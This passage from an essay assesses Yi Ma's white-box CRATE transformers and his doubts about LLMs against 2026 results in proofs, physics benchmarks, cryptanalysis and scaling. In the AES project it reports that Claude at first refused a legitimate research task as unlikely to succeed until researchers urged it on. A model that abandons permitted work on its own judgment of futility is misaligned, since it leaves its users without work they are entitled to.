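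CRATE-α narrowed the gap with GPT-2. On OpenWebText, a collection of web pages, the 120-million-parameter version scored 3.14 and the standard GPT-2 scored 2.85, which means that CRATE-α gave the correct next token a probability about 25% lower on geometric average. Yang and colleagues stopped training it at 55% of the planned steps because they lacked time and computing power, so a full run would probably have done somewhat better. Even so, the smaller GPT-2, with about half the parameters, did better than CRATE-α, scoring 3.04.

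Ma's group has since changed the attention step itself. Standard attention compares every token with every other, so doubling the length of a text quadruples the number of comparisons. *Token Statistics Transformer* (2024) reformulates the rate-reduction objective and derives from it an operation whose computation only doubles when the text length does. It reports that networks with this operation perform competitively with conventional transformers on images, language and long sequences. This is probably the best case for Ma's method as a source of new designs, because the reduction in computation came from the mathematics. But Ma acknowledged in the interview that other researchers had already found designs by experiment, such as Mamba, whose computation also grows linearly with text length.

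In 2023 the group hid later tokens from its language model by adding the mask that GPT models use, without deriving it from its theory. In their 2026 textbook, Buchanan and colleagues derive a version of CRATE with this restriction from their principles.

### Is computing power the obstacle?

Ma says the field lacks large white-box models because universities cannot afford them. He told Machine Learning Street Talk that his group could use a couple of hundred processors at most, with which it had taken CRATE and the Token Statistics Transformer only to about the scale of GPT-2 and ImageNet. He added that the group wanted to verify the concept and had never put much engineering effort into performance. Even at this scale, training takes a lot of computation. The best CRATE-α result took about 39,000 core-hours on Google's TPU chips, though another schedule reached 84.2% with about 6,100.

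This explains why nobody knows how a CRATE with hundreds of billions of parameters would perform, but not why CRATE trailed ordinary transformers at 6 million and 60 million parameters, sizes a university can afford. Some of that shortfall may reflect the years other researchers have spent tuning standard transformers. But the eight-point gain from redesigning the sparsifying step, with the training held constant, shows that the original design also contributed.

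The host asked Ma why OpenAI was still using the standard transformer when better designs existed. Ma replied that scaling up brings in other factors. He said the work his group had scaled furthest was a simplified version of DINO, a method for training vision networks, which it had scaled to a few hundred million (he did not say clearly whether he meant parameters or images). He said the simplified version removed dozens of settings that engineers would otherwise have to tune, and performed better than the original. He also said, "I do believe that Meta and Google are doing something about Dino, simplified Dino." This is weak evidence that a frontier laboratory has adopted the method, because Ma named no product or published model. Even if one had, it would not mean that anyone had replaced the transformer in an LLM, because DINO is for vision networks.

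### Does the derivation support Ma's criticism of transformers?

Yu and colleagues conclude from their derivation that large models such as GPT-4 are unlikely to do anything beyond "purely mechanical data compression (encoding) and interpolation (decoding)". The reasoning is that if a transformer's layers are compression steps, then compression is all that a transformer does.

The derivation is too weak to support this conclusion. It applies to a modified layer with one shared matrix per head, a restriction that the layers in GPT-4 and similar models don't have. Even for CRATE, it describes the form of each step but not what the whole network computes after training. Similarly, knowing that every step in a computer chip is a simple logical operation tells us very little about which programs the chip can run.

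If anything, the derivation makes the standard transformer look better. Ma complains that the industry finds its designs by trial and error, but by his own account that search arrived at something close to what his principles recommend. He argued on Machine Learning Street Talk that the few designs to survive must have captured something right. His remaining objection to the architecture is that it is wasteful and poorly understood. Those are real drawbacks, but not reasons to think that a transformer cannot be intelligent.

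CRATE's parameters also stay fixed after training, which is the property Ma objects to most in LLMs. If a CRATE model matched GPT-2's performance exactly, it would show that a transformer can be made easier to interpret without performing worse, but by Ma's definition it would be no more intelligent than GPT-2.

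## What has the progress of language models since then shown?

Most of the striking results of 2026 came from agents, which are LLMs connected to software that lets them run programs, search the literature and act on what they find. Several of these results are relevant to Ma's doubts about abstraction, because nobody had written down the answers before the models found them.

### Results that no training text contained

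On 6 October 2026 OpenAI released a proof of the Unique Games Conjecture. The conjecture concerns puzzles about colouring a set of points, where each rule links two points so that the colour of one determines the colour of the other. If some colouring obeys every rule, it is easy to find by choosing a colour for one point and following the rules from there. The problem becomes difficult when no colouring obeys every rule. The conjecture states that, with enough colours, it is NP-hard to tell puzzles where some colouring obeys nearly all the rules from puzzles where every colouring breaks almost all of them. An efficient method for telling them apart would therefore also solve a huge class of other problems that computer scientists believe to be intractable.

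In *The Mathocalypse*, the theorist Scott Aaronson (2026) reported that the proof came with a certificate from Lean, a program that checks each step of a formal proof, and that apparently no human had understood it yet. His wife, Dana Moshkovitz, had worked on the conjecture for years. Proofs in this area typically rewrite a candidate solution in a redundant code, so that a checker can probably detect a bad solution by reading only a few places. In comments on Aaronson's blog *Shtetl-Optimized* (2026), Moshkovitz said that she found the paper almost impossible to read without AI help and that the proof "invents a completely new bizarre code", built recursively and unlike the standard ones. People had supplied the conjecture and the earlier work the paper cites, but not this code.

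Specialists had not expected the proof so soon. Gasarch (2026), in *AI, Math, the document-drop. Non-Tech Thoughts*, recalled thinking in January that it would take another 10 to 20 years. He also joked that AI is "merely combining known ideas", unlike most mathematicians, though combining known ideas is a large part of human mathematics too. An OpenAI model had done something similar in May, when it disproved a 1946 conjecture of Paul Erdős about how many pairs of points in a plane can lie exactly one unit apart. According to Quanta Magazine (2026), the model used ideas from a distant field, and mathematicians substantially improved its result within weeks.

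Aaronson (2026), in *I've been drinking wine in my kitchen*, described further results from November, when Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, released proofs of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis and Valiant's conjecture. Valiant's conjecture is that no reasonably small sequence of additions and multiplications can compute the permanent, a close relative of the determinant. OpenAI released its own proof of the conjecture on the same day, with a somewhat weaker bound, so the two proofs were not copies of one argument.

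Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) describes how the Claude Mythos Preview model found an attack on HAWK, a digital signature scheme designed to resist forgery even by quantum computers. HAWK had survived two years of expert review as a candidate for a US standard. Its security depends on a lattice, a regular grid of points in many dimensions. Cryptographers had proved that finding a certain kind of symmetry in the lattice would permit an attack, but they did not know whether HAWK's lattice had one that could feasibly be found. The model found such a symmetry, which cut the expected computation needed to recover a key for the smallest version of HAWK from 2⁶⁴ to 2³⁸, a factor of about 67 million. Larger keys remain impractical to attack.

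The researcher who supervised this work was not an expert on lattices and mostly advised on keeping track of ideas and choosing software. The search took about 60 hours and cost roughly $100,000. Earlier cryptographers arguably contributed more than the supervisor, because their theorem had shown what was worth looking for.

In a second project, Anthropic's researchers asked Claude to improve attacks on a shortened version of AES, the most widely used cipher of its type. Claude at first refused, saying that people had studied AES too thoroughly for anything easy to remain, as one might expect from a system that only repeats received opinion. The researchers sent a few short messages that urged it to look for something new but contained no cryptographic ideas. After several days, it found a technique that made the best previous attack of its type 200 to 800 times faster.

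### Memorised physics

*TheoPhysEval* (Chandra, Mahajan and colleagues, 2026) covers a broader sample of less original work. It contains 50 unpublished calculations collected from specialists in theoretical physics, and a typical one would take a world expert about a day or less. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra solved 49 of them. The researchers initially marked several more of its answers wrong, but when they checked, they found that the errors were in the experts' solutions.

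Astra still solved 46 of the problems without web access, although many depend on formulas from research papers. Chandra and colleagues infer that leading models have memorised much of the physics literature. Ma would say the same, but memory does not explain the difference between the models. One problem required the four-dimensional equivalent of a published calculation about a five-dimensional spacetime. Gemini 3.8 Flash and GLM 5.3 used the published five-dimensional formulas unchanged, while Astra and Claude Opus 5.5 adapted them correctly. Opus made a similar mistake on another problem, taking its starting data from a related paper when the question specified different data.

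Chandra and colleagues call these "turn-the-crank" problems because known techniques can solve them. They say agents have not yet made a notable breakthrough in theoretical physics. In their experience, agents have poor taste in problems and are bad at switching to a simpler, equally interesting question when the first proves too hard. For Ma, abstraction includes forming new concepts as well as deducing consequences. Models are now very strong at deduction, and the Unique Games proof shows that they can invent a mathematical object to make a proof work. There is still no evidence that they can form a new theory of the physical world.

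### Could a model emulate deduction without understanding it?

Ma could reply that these models emulate deduction without grasping why the steps are necessary. New results alone do not refute this, since a pocket calculator can produce sums that nobody has done before. But a model would have to emulate more than the style of a proof, because Lean rejects any step that does not follow. It could have copied a general way of working, in which it tries a construction, looks for the flaw and tries another, much as a graduate student learns to do.

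A test can distinguish emulation from understanding only if an emulator would perform differently on it from a system that understands. An emulator should do worse as problems become less like its examples, and it should keep using a familiar method when the assumption behind it no longer holds. One could test this by changing a defining property of a newly invented object, such as the code in the Unique Games proof, and asking a model which steps of the proof now fail and why. No existing text would contain the answer. The five-dimensional formulas were a mild test of this sort, and some models failed it.

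Researchers can also look inside a network. *Scaling works. These researchers are betting billions it isn't enough*, an article in the online magazine Transformer, describes two studies that did so. In one, a small GPT model was trained on lists of moves from the board game Othello, without being shown the board or the rules. The model came to represent the board internally and used this representation to play. In the other, a network learned to give almost perfect driving directions in New York, but its internal map was full of nonsensical routes. Judged only by their answers, the two networks would have looked equally knowledgeable. If researchers could locate a model's reason for a step in a proof, and show that altering it changed the conclusion in the appropriate way, it would be hard to say how the model's "emulation" still differed from reasoning.

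Aaronson (2026), in *The Age of Wonders and Terrors*, complains that sceptics play a "neverending shell game", responding to each achievement by claiming that nobody ever denied it was possible. That complaint would be unfair to Ma, who left open in December 2025 whether LLMs could reason abstractly.

### How much of the loop have developers closed?

Reinforcement learning with automatically checked answers closes part of Ma's loop during training, because the results of the model's attempts change its parameters. According to Transformer, this kind of training accounts for much of the recent progress in reasoning, coding and computer use. It works less well in open-ended situations, where it is hard to tell which action deserves the reward. People still choose the tasks and supply the checker.

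Agents close another part of the loop while they work. In the HAWK project, one agent rejected the key idea as infeasible, but a second found a way to exploit it, and the two exchanged messages until they agreed that they had an effective attack. The model then built software to run the attack from start to finish, which could have shown that the attack didn't work. This is roughly the kind of verification and self-correction that Ma, in Shanghai, said large models lacked. It was not reliable, though, since a person had to talk Claude out of giving up on AES.

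None of these corrections changed the model's parameters. Developers still normally freeze the parameters when training ends, so deployed LLMs do not yet learn lastingly from experience in Ma's sense. They can keep notes, however, and good notes are enough for many purposes. In the AES project, one agent wrote a report on the central idea and later agents developed it, so the discovery outlasted the original session.

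Notes are a poor substitute for practice. Someone learning the violin improves in ways she can't write down, so a beginner who read her diary would still play like a beginner. A model with fixed parameters is like that beginner at the start of each new session, however good its notes are. A developer can train the next model on records of what the last one did, but the improvement then comes with a new generation, as in Ma's comparison with DNA. The past year has weakened this criticism less than his others.

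### Grounding without a body

Progress in the physical world has been slower. Chandra and colleagues' problems included the flow of a fluid over a flat plate. A model can solve this by writing a simulation, which requires physical reasoning but no skill at moving through the world. According to an article in Transformer, LLMs have been trained on a vast amount of text about driving and still cannot drive a car. The article's writer passed her driving test after about 50 hours of supervised practice. Waymo's specialised system can drive, but it has covered more than 200 million miles of road and billions more in simulation, and it still makes odd mistakes.

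Some newer systems learn from video. V-JEPA 2, from Meta, predicts an abstract summary of what will happen next rather than every pixel. A robot using it learned to move objects it had not seen before on command. This is a modest success for an approach that, like Ma's, emphasizes compact representations. Systems that simulate whole environments are less mature. Google's Genie 3 can generate realistic scenes from a text prompt, but an agent can explore them for only a few minutes and do little beyond walking and jumping. Oliver Cameron, whose company Odyssey builds such systems, described the current ones as "sort of GPT-2 equivalents".

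Ma is right that LLMs lack abilities that a cat has. But they have proved major theorems anyway, which he gave no one reason to expect. In his history of intelligence, animals learned to act in the world (the second stage) long before people developed mathematics (the fourth). LLMs have done some of the work of the fourth stage with very little of the second, which suggests that the stages describe how intelligence happened to develop on Earth, not an order that every intelligent system must follow.

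### Larger models or better methods?

Testing Ma's claim about scaling requires separating the effects of a model's size from those of everything else developers do to it, and figures that OpenAI and Anthropic published in late 2026 help with this. *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026) explains that pretraining loss, the average penalty per token, does not depend on the reinforcement learning that follows. If a model becomes more capable while its pretraining loss stays the same, the improvement must have come from something other than pretraining.

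*Anthropic Publishes Claude's Loss Curve* (Faisal, 2026) reports Kaplan's comparison of four OpenAI models. The scores are from Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines results from many benchmarks.

| Model | Pretraining loss | Capability score |
|---|---:|---:|
| GPT-4o | about 0.90 | 127 |
| o1 | about 0.90 | 142.5 |
| o3 | about 0.90 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | about 0.88 | 137 |

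o3 scored 22 points higher on the index than GPT-4o, with almost the same loss. *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026) attributes much of the gain to reinforcement learning. GPT-4.5, a larger model, beat GPT-4o by 10 points, and this comparison is probably the closest public example of enlarging a model while holding the method fixed. Greater size helped, but reinforcement learning helped more. The index does not separate familiar problems from unfamiliar ones, so it cannot show whether the extra size produced the kind of generality Ma had in mind.

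Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, notes that OpenAI's pretraining loss barely changed between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, almost three years later, and concludes that its progress in that period came almost entirely from later stages of training and from models that reason at length before answering. Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* reports that GPT-5 set a new state of the art with less computing power than its predecessor. Epoch AI also found, in *AI capabilities progress has sped up*, that the best score on its index began to rise almost twice as fast in April 2024, around the time reasoning models arrived.

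Pretraining then began to improve quickly again. Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026), in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, analysed 13 OpenAI models for METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems. The loss on a fixed sample of OpenAI's own code fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by about 0.156 a year after that. If the loss uses natural logarithms, as is usual, the probability the models assigned to the correct token rose by about 2% a year before the change and about 17% a year after it.

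This should not be credited to scale alone, because on one account size and method improved together. A pseudonymous LessWrong commentator, gw (2026), argues in *gw's Shortform* that OpenAI had failed to enlarge its pretraining runs for two years, then fixed the problem, applied two years of accumulated research and scaled up, all within a few months. Broader measures of ability also did not speed up in the same way. Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026) reports METR's tentative explanation that models differ in how well they use long outputs, which a measure of single-token prediction would miss.

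Kaplan writes that algorithmic progress has dominated recent growth in capabilities, and that most Claude models released in 2026 took fewer than 10²⁶ operations to train. Yet he also thinks that computing power may still be the most important resource for AI research. Both can be true because researchers use computing power to find better methods as well as to train larger models. In *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, Tadepalli (2026) models progress as proportional to labour^0.55 × compute^0.45. By that formula, doubling the computing power available for experiments speeds up progress by 37% if labour stays the same.

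Some methods are also worth using only at scale. *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?* (Davidson, 2026) illustrates this with invented numbers for mixture of experts, a design that uses only part of the network for each token. The design might save about 10% in a small training run but make a large one four times as efficient. In that case, the division of credit between method and scale would depend on the size of the run.

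Ma can therefore be right that enlarging pretrained networks would not have been enough, while people who call LLMs a dead end are wrong. The step from GPT-4o to o3 required a different way of training, but o3 is still an LLM. Someone who concluded from the stall in OpenAI's pretraining loss after GPT-4 that LLMs could not improve much further would not have expected most of the progress described here.

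### Have expectations been disappointed?

In mathematics, models have gone well beyond what most experts expected. Aaronson recalls that twenty years ago even his most sceptical colleagues would have agreed that the time to panic would be when AI solved one of the Clay Millennium Problems, a set of open questions with million-dollar prizes. Chandra and colleagues list one of them, on the Navier–Stokes equations of fluid flow, among the problems that agents solved in 2026. There is still no machine that learns a job by doing it, or robot that can run a household. Demis Hassabis, who heads Google DeepMind, has put the chance that general intelligence still needs "one or two big ideas" at about 50%.

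Financial results are weak evidence either way. Revenue shows that customers find a product useful, but a store of knowledge could be useful without being intelligent. Share prices depend on borrowing costs, competition and how much companies spend on data centres, so they can fall even if the models keep improving and Ma is wrong about LLMs.

Investors are also funding companies that pursue alternatives to scaling LLMs, including some with no product to sell. Transformer reports that Yann LeCun's AMI Labs, which works on systems that learn how the world behaves, and David Silver's Ineffable Intelligence, which aims to build machines that learn from their own experience without human data, have each raised more than $1 billion. Fei-Fei Li's World Labs is also building models of the physical world, while Yuan Cao's Unreasonable Labs combines LLMs with symbolic reasoning. LeCun's view is close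 to Ma's: "We are not going to get to human-level AI just by scaling LLMs."
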